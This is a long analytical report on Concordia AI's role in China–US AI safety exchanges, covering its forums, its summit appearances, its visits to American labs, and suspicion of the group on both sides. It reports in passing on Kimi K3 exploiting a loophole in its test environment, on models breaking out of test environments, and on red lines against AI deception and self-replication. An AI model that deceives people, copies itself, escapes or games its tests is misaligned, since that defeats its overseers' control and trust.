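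In the same report, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that China sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American lead. A foreigner who read only Wagner's comment might therefore expect an agreement sooner than is likely. Concordia has some reason to stress common ground, since its work abroad depends on it.

Introductions are harder to trace because people usually make them in private. On 5 July 2024, at a forum in Shanghai, Tse chaired a discussion between Chris Meserole and two Chinese evaluators, Wei Kai of CAICT (the industry ministry's think tank) and Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body set up by leading American developers. According to Concordia AI, he wanted both countries to agree on the meaning of terms such as "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

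By 2026 Meserole and Tse were both on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities for AI safety. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists the committee's 14 members, and six of the 13 besides Tse had spoken at his 2024 forum. Concordia may have helped to build this network, but several members had met earlier. Bengio and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, helped to convene a dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists in 2023. Concordia's contacts probably benefit younger researchers more than scientists this well known, though nobody publishes a record of its introductions.

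### Concordia's forums in Shanghai

Concordia AI says it ran the session on frontier safety at a conference organised by Tsinghua and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology on 9 December 2023. It has since hosted its own forum each summer at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's flagship AI event.

A deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government opened the 2024 forum, which covered safety research, testing, guidance and international cooperation. In one session, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, discussed the first official AI talks between China and the United States, held in Geneva that May. Both acknowledged that the two governments might have expected different things from the talks. Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, made the same point more bluntly in its *From Geneva* (2026),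 calling the talks "shambolic".

Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, told the 2024 forum that the two countries should aim for "safety in parallel" before "safety by agreement". He meant that experts could compare good practice and each country could adopt what suited it, without waiting for a deal between their leaders. If he is right, the results of these contacts should show up first in each country's own standards and company rules.

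Concordia hosted another forum in July 2025. In its *Special Edition* (2025), Concordia AI counted 16 smaller forums on AI safety and governance, one more than the year before, out of more than 100 at the conference. It also co-hosted a private workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua institutes on early warning and crisis coordination, or how countries could spot a dangerous AI incident and contact each other in time. The workshop followed the Chatham House rule, so participants could repeat what they heard but not say who had said it.

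The July 2026 conference was much grander. Xi attended for the first time, and the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counted 1,568 experts, including 432 foreign speakers. Concordia's forum that month included Bengio, the American sociologist Alondra Nelson, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology. They discussed open-weight models and recursive self-improvement, according to Concordia AI. Tse told Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, that he was hearing more concern in China about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

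Senior Chinese and foreign experts would meet in Shanghai even without Concordia. On 18 July Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) held its own forum at the conference. More than 300 people from governments, UN agencies, universities and companies attended, according to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). The institute's dean, Xue Lan, also spoke at Concordia's forum.

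Concordia's forums include more of the people who build and test models than the eight dialogues between China and Western countries that Concordia counted in 2024 did. Those dialogues mainly drew foreign policy and military experts, with fewer scientists, company staff and specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Concordia's forum that year had whole sessions on why safety training fails and how to test models, with speakers who did that work.

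### Speaking in Seoul

In May 2024 Tse spoke at the ministers' session of the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to the British summit. His organisation, Concordia AI, says it was one of ten academic and civil society organisations invited. He told the session that at least one government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories in China were already testing models for threats such as cyberattacks. University groups were studying whether models could act autonomously or help someone misuse chemistry and biology. Tse had no authority to speak for China's government, but he could describe work that ministers from other countries might not have known about.

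Tse also asked governments to agree on "red lines" that AI should not cross. Two months earlier, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing had agreed on five, including deceiving people and copying itself without human approval. He asked governments to set up a testing network covering every major centre of AI development, and to decide in advance what to do if a model came close to a red line, such as requiring more research and closer human oversight until its developer had proved it safe.

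The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI discussed the misuse of science only in biology, and Tse also asked its writers, who included Kwan Yee Ng, to add chemistry. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 75 experts oversaw the report, and 30 countries, the United Nations and the European Union supported it.

The first full edition, published in January 2025, covered biological and chemical attacks together, a change Tse had asked for, and his colleague Ng was one of the writers. But OpenAI had already grouped chemical and biological weapons in its safety framework in December 2023, so others could easily have suggested the same change. Tse and Ng may have helped, but the report doesn't show who was responsible for which change, so it is also hard to measure Ng's influence on the rest of the text.

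### The American visits of autumn 2026

Politico reported on 18 November 2026 that Concordia had briefed American AI companies, in a story that SFist, a San Francisco news site, summarised the same day (Maxwell, 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of*). In October a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters and explained China's approach to AI safety to technical staff and other employees. Concordia also met technology companies in New York and Washington, and took part in an invitation-only conference in Berkeley and events around the UN General Assembly. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia hosted.

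Tse and Ng said they had discussed Chinese research, safety concerns and a possible international effort to slow the development of more powerful systems. Ng said the Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did. They also asked how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks. Concordia could draw on its own research to answer that question, but it could only report what influential people in China were saying about a slowdown.

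In December, at a conference where Concordia had chaired a session three years earlier, the government adviser Gao Wen said that "development is paramount". The South China Morning Post reported his remarks, and Free Press Journal summarised them in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gong Ke, who was also there and directs a Chinese institute on AI strategy, thought that evidence and market forces should set the pace of development.

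Both supported some limits. Gao would restrict systems that could rewrite their own goals or go beyond their original design, and Gong wanted to require companies to report incidents. A good intermediary would pass on these proposals along with the refusal, because an American who heard only the refusal might miss the chance of a narrower agreement.

Gao's position also shows that attendance is weak evidence of influence. He co-wrote the 2021 article on the risks of AGI and spoke at Concordia's forum in 2024, so he has taken the subject seriously for years, but he still opposes a general slowdown.

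Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had already met delegates from Tsinghua and Chinese state-backed bodies at confidential talks in Geneva in July and October 2023. DailyAI, citing the Financial Times, reported that the large Chinese AI companies were absent. A delegation from a state laboratory would probably have had more trouble getting into OpenAI's offices in 2026, so the visit plausibly happened because an independent group was available, though neither OpenAI nor Concordia has said so.

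### The Safe AI Forum and the universities

The Safe AI Forum, which organises the best-known contacts between Chinese and Western AI scientists, is based in the West. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded it after helping FAR AI, an American research group, arrange the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in Oxford in October 2023. The forum now runs the dialogue series. FAR AI housed the forum until it became independent in the second half of 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

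The dialogues bring together leading scientists and policy experts, who usually publish a joint statement. The fourth took place in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate; Andrew Yao, a Chinese computer scientist; and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Earlier statements had mostly described future dangers, but the Shanghai statement warned that some existing systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' attempts to control them. Tse took part and signed it as one of many experts.

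Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists met during the Cold War. Pugwash contributed to several arms control agreements and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The first of those agreements, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, came six years after the first Pugwash meeting in 1957. The AI dialogues began in 2023, so it is too early to expect a treaty from them.

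Concordia doesn't have the prestige to produce a statement like the Shanghai one on its own. Hinton's and Yao's signatures show governments that eminent scientists on both sides agree, whereas a statement from Concordia mainly conveys its own views. The Safe AI Forum can also hold meetings outside both countries, in places such as Venice, but in mainland China it presumably needs a Chinese partner under the Overseas NGO Law. Concordia could not be that partner if it is registered as a company.

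Track II dialogues run by universities and think tanks draw people with more political experience. At one in August 2024, the Chinese side included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington. Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary, and Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, chaired the American side, according to CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024). Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run another since October 2019, according to Xu's *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (2025).

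CISS also held a dialogue with the Carnegie Endowment in April 2025 (CISS, 2025). CISS's *SUMMARY AND KEY OUTCOMES* (2026) describes four more dialogues on AI and international security, held with European experts in 2024 and 2025. Concordia would struggle to match Tsinghua's contacts on military questions.

R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, told Brookings that such meetings let experts explore ideas that governments can later deny. He doubted that any Track II dialogue had better access than official talks. Hass, his colleague, said some of their meetings seemed to achieve nothing, while others moved things forward quickly. The dialogue has run for seven years, longer than any AI safety group in China has publicly done comparable work.

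Concordia can do more between meetings. Its staff test models, follow draft standards and sit on Chinese committees. They can also talk to a company's engineers without a former minister leading the delegation. A Tsinghua professor could do some of this, but would be more likely to need a state university's approval to travel, and foreign companies may see the professor as closer to the government.

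Western researchers can also go to China themselves. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes how three Americans spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026, making the case that loss of control threatens both countries. They spoke at two established conferences and met officials, researchers and company representatives, and they don't mention any help from Concordia. People with good contacts evidently don't need an intermediary for a short visit, but they would find it harder to know what had changed a month after they went home.

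### What can be traced to these contacts?

The spread of the five red lines is the easiest to trace. The scientists agreed on them in Beijing in March 2024, and Tse repeated them to ministers in Seoul that May. In July 2025, Concordia and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory took up these ideas in a risk framework that set red lines for dangers including deception and self-replication, and the laboratory tested leading models against them.

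Even this is weak evidence that Concordia caused the change. Premier Li Qiang had spoken of red lines for AI at Davos in January 2024, two months before the scientists met, and Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, had proposed yellow and red lines that summer. Concordia more likely helped turn a popular idea into a usable text than introduced the idea to China.

The Chinese companies' safety pledges also changed in July 2025. A new item committed signatories to take part in global dialogues on AI safety, but to nothing beyond that. The new version dropped references to AI agents and AI in robots, and the number of signatories rose from 17 to 22. Concordia's role in both the original and the revised pledges is unclear.

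A link to the governments' agreements would be more valuable. After Xi and Trump met in September 2026, China and the US announced a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. Concordia had co-hosted its workshop on crisis coordination 14 months earlier, but no public record connects the two, and officials could have got the idea from many places, including the longer-running dialogues. By December it was unclear whether the mechanism was working, and the officials in charge did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

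The Carnegie Endowment found that AI safety gained legitimacy as a possible policy priority in China partly because prominent Chinese figures took part in foreign forums such as the British summit. They also signed the 2023 statement that AI could cause human extinction. These figures deserve most of the credit, because their rank gave the subject weight at home. Concordia played a smaller part as one of many advocates for inviting China to the summit.

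## Why do both sides distrust the intermediaries, and are they right?

Some Americans suspect that Chinese talk of AI safety is meant to slow the United States down, and some Chinese suspect that American talk is meant to slow China down. Concordia AI can attract both suspicions because it sits on Chinese committees and briefs American laboratories. Each suspicion has some basis in what governments and companies have done, but nobody has published evidence that Concordia serves either side. There is better support for the milder criticism that Concordia tends to present broad official statements about AI risk as signs of concern about catastrophe. Other analysts interpret the same statements more cautiously.

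### What Western critics fear

An organisation that needs Beijing's tolerance has good reason to make Beijing look responsible. It could overstate how much officials worry about catastrophic risk, keep quiet about censorship and military AI, or spread arguments that help China compete. Concordia's leaders, for example, would not need orders to do this, because their committee seats are valuable and they can work out which findings might lose them a seat.

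Chinese officials may have reasons besides worry to talk about AI safety. Singer and colleagues thought the party's support for CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, might come largely from wanting to take part in global discussions. At the first official AI talks between the two countries, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks. The Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Carnegie's researchers advised against any deal that traded chips for safety promises. If officials sometimes use safety as a bargaining tool, a list of their statements about it will make them look more worried than they are.

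Scientists' statements have a similar weakness. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, China's politics make it hard to take experts' public views at face value. The piece also describes the views of three prominent experts as broadly reasonable but sometimes fuzzy, as if they had rarely been challenged.

The accusation of foreign influence has reached Congress, but critics there have so far aimed it at professors. On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel at the Capitol on "the existential threat of AI". Two of the four speakers were Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who advises China's State Council, and Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Fox News that Americans should discuss AI's dangers but shouldn't "partner with foreign adversaries" to do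 it. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, complained that Sanders was giving China a say in American policy just after Beijing had blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders.

The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) makes the fullest version of the charge. The institute points out that Chinese state media warn Americans about the cost and pollution of data centres while the Chinese state pays up to half the energy bills of its own. Sanders had proposed a moratorium on new American data centres a month before the panel. Xue and Zeng had both appeared often in state media, and the institute concludes that they were carrying Beijing's message into the Senate. In a letter published in June, the Republican senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate the whole campaign, including the panel (Senator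 Cotton's office, 2026).

Cotton relied mainly on the institute's report, so these accusations are less independent than they seem. The institute has an interest in discrediting opponents of data centres because it campaigns for American computing infrastructure. It also wrongly claimed that Xue had gone on Chinese television to criticise export controls less than three months before the panel. By its own dates, the gap was 14 months. Its description of Xue as a government affiliate is accurate, and Americans who invite him should know it. But he spoke openly under his own name, and the institute offers no evidence that anyone in Beijing told him what to say.

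Cotton doesn't mention Concordia in his letter, and no member of Congress appears to have accused it by name. A critic could easily extend the argument to Concordia, since Xue has spoken at its forum and Tse has made a similar case for cooperation in the American press.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the leading American laboratories to slow down, and Chinese state media attacked him. This counts against the theory that Beijing is using fear of AI to slow America, because his request should have suited such a plan.

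### The Chinese reaction to Amodei

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei called for American companies to slow down, but only by as much as their lead over China allowed. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes his aim to "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". That meant tighter controls on chips and measures against "distillation", which is training a model on a rival model's outputs. In Washington, Qian asked supporters of this approach how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that the United States would always want a bigger lead.

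Beijing dismissed the American warnings as "fearmongering", according to Thorbecke's *AI armageddon looks different from China*. Global Times, a party newspaper, and China Daily both questioned Amodei's motives, according to a Financial Times report by Olcott, Leahy and colleagues, which the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan translated into Arabic. Global Times quoted an unnamed expert who thought those motives were mainly commercial and said Amodei risked turning a shared problem into a contest that only one country could win.

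Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua scholar, wants cooperation, which makes her disappointment more telling. Her institute had just held informal talks with Americans. She told the Financial Times that Chinese safety experts wanted to work with the United States on the most serious risks, but that the essay suggested there was less room for this than they had expected. Tying the subject to American national security made cooperation harder still. Her hopes were already modest. In May she had called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and suggested narrower steps, such as exchanges on how to test models and a way to notify each other of incidents.

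Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, thought accusations of distillation created political pressure that got in the way of technical cooperation. American security agencies had accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and others of copying American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Chinese officials denied it.

Amodei has since made the link between safety and containment more explicit. In an essay on 30 November, he called for a law that would let the American government halt the development of dangerous models and backed three bills to tighten export controls, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Chinese critics are therefore right that he wants to keep China behind. Their claim that his safety concern is a pretence is weaker, because Anthropic had just delayed work on a new model by at least six weeks, even though the leading developers are often only a few months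 apart. The Trump administration has also rejected his proposals for regulation.

People outside China share some of the suspicion. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Pakistan told the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan belongs to a new AI organisation that China launched, so it is hardly neutral. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, has less reason to take China's side. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he said that many of the AI companies' fears were genuine, but that cheap rivals, many of them Chinese, also threatened their business. American companies have argued from Chinese competition before. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Mark Zuckerberg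 told senators in 2018 that restricting American innovation would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

The Chinese case is weakest when it treats the dangers of AI as another country's problem. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating, and suggested that developers might have to speed up to feel them. But the same column reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had exploited a loophole in the closed environment where an American firm was testing it. The founder of DeepSeek has also co-written a paper warning that AI agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

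None of this is directly about Concordia. But Tse and Ng discussed a possible international slowdown with Americans in October, weeks after the state press had denounced the idea, and Tse and Concordia have formal ties to British and American organisations. Anyone in Beijing who wanted to present them as promoters of a foreign agenda could cite these talks and ties. No official or state newspaper appears to have done so, perhaps because discussing a proposal is different from supporting it and Concordia also explains Chinese objections abroad.

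### Is China taking AI safety seriously?

Tse made his best-known case to Americans in a 2025 essay for Time magazine, "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.", answering the argument that America shouldn't regulate AI because China won't. That argument is influential. When Kimi K3 did well in July 2026, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, cited its performance to argue against government approval of new models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that he had earlier called money for work on AI risk "propaganda money" and contrasted American pessimism with Chinese optimism, citing a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent of Americans.

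Tse's claim therefore matters in an American dispute, and people on both sides of it have reasons to believe or reject him that have nothing to do with China. Concordia AI's *Op-Ed* reprints the opening paragraphs, which contain five main pieces of evidence:

- Xi Jinping chaired a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 and warned of "unprecedented" risks.
- The national emergency response plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks.
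- Regulators require safety assessments before release and had removed more than 3,500 AI products from the market.
- China issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined.
- The number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year.

These are specific claims about public events that other people can check. But only the fifth is about frontier safety alone, and it is based on Concordia's own count and measures what researchers do rather than what the government does. The registration tests that companies must pass are mostly about political and social content, so regulators probably removed most of the 3,500 products for breaking rules on content or registration. A count of standards doesn't show how many deal with catastrophic risk. In the emergency plan, "safety" presumably translates the broader word *anquan*.

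The Politburo session is better evidence, because Xi's attention can change what officials do. Singer and colleagues thought a recent speech by Xi, probably given at that session, suggested that the scientists and scholars behind CnAISDA were influencing the leadership.

Tse also quotes Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, who told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. Tse concludes that Chinese leaders see safety as "a prerequisite". That is a fair reading, but in Ding's metaphor the brakes are there to let the car go faster. Concordia AI put the remarks at the top of its newsletter's early 2025 issue and summarised them as a warning about unrestrained competition, leaving out the part about acceleration.

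Tse has sometimes been more restrained. His remark that Beijing sees AI as something like electricity or the car is much closer to what other analysts say than his essay's title, which an editor may have chosen.

### How other analysts read the same evidence

Five other accounts cover roughly the same ground as Tse's, and their authors disagree with each other less than the public argument would suggest.

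| Analyst | How real is official concern? | What the analyst stresses |
|---|---|---|
| Singer and colleagues, 2025 | Real among leading experts; the leadership may mainly want a place in global talks | No demanding tests of Chinese frontier models |
| Chan, 2026 | Limited but growing, especially about cyberattacks and runaway AI | Political and social risks come first |
| Schaefer, 2026 | Real, but no reason for China to slow down | Beijing might hide a serious incident |
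| Corvino, 2026 | Neither indifferent nor converted | Independent groups have almost no money |
| Labenz, 2026 | Real at the top and in universities | Weaker safeguards and broken company pledges |

Kyle Chan, who writes on Chinese technology, challenges Tse's title most directly in *China is scared of AI* (2026). He thinks Western safety experts too often assume that China shares their worries. Chinese leaders fear deepfakes of politicians, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan, and unrest that could threaten the party. Chinese companies are working on AI that improves itself, but they have less computing power and expect a dangerous acceleration to be far off, so they see little reason to slow down now.

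Chan also finds signs of change. A senior official at the internet regulator has warned of "extreme loss of control", citing incidents in which American models broke out of their test environments. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI risks the day after Amodei's. According to Thorbecke, Chen put threats to social stability first and cyber threats second, and didn't mention human extinction. A person close to Chinese regulators told the Financial Times that the ministry's warning was partly a signal to Washington that AI was worth discussing at the coming summit.

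Kendra Schaefer's most useful point for foreigners is about what would happen after an accident. Her firm, Trivium China, says a major security incident could persuade Beijing to restrict the release of open models, but China's handling of COVID-19 suggests that officials would do so while keeping the details to themselves. That matters for the channel for reporting AI incidents that the two governments announced in September. At least in its opening, Tse's essay concentrates on rules and plans, which show what officials intend to do before an accident rather than how open they would be afterwards.

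Nathan Labenz comes closest to Tse's view. He accepts that Chinese models have weaker safeguards, but in The Cognitive Revolution he argues that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the difference, and that other American companies look much more like Chinese ones. He also reports that in 2023 the Chinese government held up the launch of chatbots for about six months while it wrote standards, so it has slowed its own industry before. He thinks the cynical reading of Xi's phrase "loss of control" as a reference to social control is incomplete rather than wrong.

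Labenz is more critical of the companies. Chinese firms that joined an international pledge in Seoul in 2024 promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. They did not, and he considers this a real failure. AI Frontiers had already reported it in 2025, adding that compliance elsewhere was patchy and that DeepSeek was missing from the second round of China's own pledges. Labenz suspects that Chinese companies see setting standards as the government's job.

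An investor in two Chinese developers told the Financial Times that AI safety hardly ever came up in investors' meetings. An executive told the paper that leading Chinese firms expect an American company to reach human-level AI first, and think that company will have to answer the ethical questions. These sources were anonymous and few, but they had no obvious reason to make their own industry look careless.

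Tse and the other analysts therefore disagree mainly about how high a priority safety is. Tse calls it a political priority and a prerequisite for speed, while AI Frontiers calls frontier safety "a secondary priority" behind development and growth. AI Frontiers' description fits more of the evidence, including Gao Wen's remark in December 2026 that development is paramount. Some later events fit Tse's view better, though. Xi spoke of loss of control a year after the essay, and officials have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models, according to the Slovenian newspaper article *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in Delo. If those visits lead to an actual limit, Tse's description will look correct but early.

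The agreement among analysts is also weaker evidence than it looks. Labenz has interviewed Tse and uses Concordia's figures on Chinese research. The Carnegie Endowment has run a workshop with Concordia. IAPS, an American think tank, wrote in 2024 that it knew of fewer warnings about catastrophe from the heads of Chinese AI companies than from their American counterparts, and it cited Concordia for several of the Chinese examples. So few people follow the subject in Chinese that a mistake by Concordia could spread to several accounts that appear independent.

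### What does Concordia leave out?

A critic would expect Concordia to avoid censorship, surveillance, military AI and the dispute over chips. A fair test would be to count how often each subject appears in a full year of its briefs and compare the result with ChinaTalk and ChinAI for the same months. Nobody appears to have published such a count, and individual documents offer mixed evidence.

Concordia AI does cover military AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, its brief from May 2026, reported Sun Chenghao's proposals on nuclear weapons. Sun thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic and wanted the two countries to agree on red lines. But Concordia's 2024 report openly excluded autonomous weapons, and Beijing already has an agreement with Washington on the nuclear question. A brief on how the Chinese army uses AI would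 be a harder test of what Concordia is willing to publish.

The same brief reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai said China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk assessment systems that the United States alone had defined. She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open models, scientific exchange or the movement of people. In reporting these objections, Concordia told Americans who hope for quick agreement something they need to know.

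Concordia didn't mention censorship in that brief, which is unremarkable in a short piece about diplomacy. More surprisingly, it left out export controls, although at the previous talks the Chinese side had wanted them lifted. It also wrote that those talks "produced" an agreement on human control of nuclear weapons later in 2024. The presidents did reach that agreement, but about six months after the talks, which may have had little to do with it. All the experts Concordia quoted favoured some form of dialogue. It said their views were not government policy, but the brief gave readers little reason to expect the hostile reaction in September.

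Concordia does report the state's control of content, usually as a neutral fact. For example, its 2024 survey listed the test for "Chinese values" without discussing how such tests affect users' freedom of speech. Concordia could reply that its subject is catastrophic risk, and that Western groups that test models for dangerous abilities seldom write about surveillance in their own countries. But those groups could criticise their governments without being shut down, so readers can infer less from their silence.

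The narrow focus can still mislead. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by someone who takes part in unofficial talks, reports that the two sides understand "AI safety" very differently. An American who reads only about Chinese policy that resembles Western safety work could arrive at a meeting expecting to discuss topics that the other side doesn't plan to discuss.

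### Which doubts can open work answer?

Concordia works mostly from public documents, and anyone who suspects it of inventing official concern can check its sources and its list of papers. For example, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has published his own annotated translation of Xi's July 2026 speech, so English readers can see what Xi said about loss of control without relying on Concordia.

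Outside testing also supports Concordia's model ratings. The American research group FAR AI tests how easily people can get models to drop their safeguards. Labenz reports that its results put developers in the same order as Concordia's, with OpenAI and Anthropic hardest to break, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok easier, and Chinese models easier still. Concordia published its ranking in both Chinese and English, which a group trying to flatter Beijing would be unlikely to do.

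Openness does less to answer the charge of selective emphasis. In principle anyone can read the documents Concordia leaves out, but most of its foreign readers don't know Chinese and wouldn't know where to look. They can compare its briefs with other newsletters, but that helps only if the others cover the same weeks.

Concordia's published work can't show what it says in private, whether it has softened a finding to keep a committee seat, or what it would publish if it had nothing to fear. Its closed briefings at companies such as OpenAI worry American critics, and Chinese security officials could have the opposite worry about them. Concordia could ease both concerns by publishing its slides or a summary after each visit. It could also publish a list of its clients and donors, though that wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks fear of the authorities influences it more than money does.

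The Chinese suspicion is harder to answer with documents, because it is mostly about the consequences of a slowdown. Someone who believes that any slowdown would keep China in second place won't change their mind after reading an accurate translation of Amodei. They might if the United States offered to slow down without tightening its chip controls, but no intermediary can arrange that.

### What suspicion costs people

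There are few documented cases of harm to people who do this work. Nobody has publicly reported that a Concordia staff member lost a visa or a job over contacts abroad, and its delegation entered the United States in October 2026. But people who are refused a visa or passed over for a post seldom say so publicly, and they may never learn why.

The clearest pressure is on Chinese citizens at American AI companies, some of whom presumably work on safety. In April 2026 the Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about Chinese espionage. According to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), they asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed and how many had privileged access to its systems. The concern has some basis, since a court convicted a former Google engineer in January of stealing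 AI trade secrets to benefit China. But the senators' questions cover every Chinese national, and a company asked to report the number has a reason to keep it low.

Supporting AI safety doesn't necessarily make people more welcoming to foreigners. Humans First, an American group that wants stronger safety rules, also wants closer scrutiny of foreign nationals at AI companies, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. In early October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, and accused him of hiding a recorder in a conference room. Concordia's delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters the same month. Another such incident could make these visits much harder to arrange, regardless of what the visitors had done.

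The harm to institutions has been more definite. After the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List in 2025, AI Frontiers expected a chilling effect on exchanges, because the limits on technical conversation are unclear even where the law allows it. If the Justice Department acted on Cotton's letter, Americans who invite Chinese speakers to discuss AI risk might have to explain themselves to investigators. In the article that described Concordia's visit, Maxwell also reported that Republican lawmakers have begun to investigate American companies that use Chinese models. All of these measures give American companies and universities a reason to decline meetings, though none is aimed at people who study AI safety.
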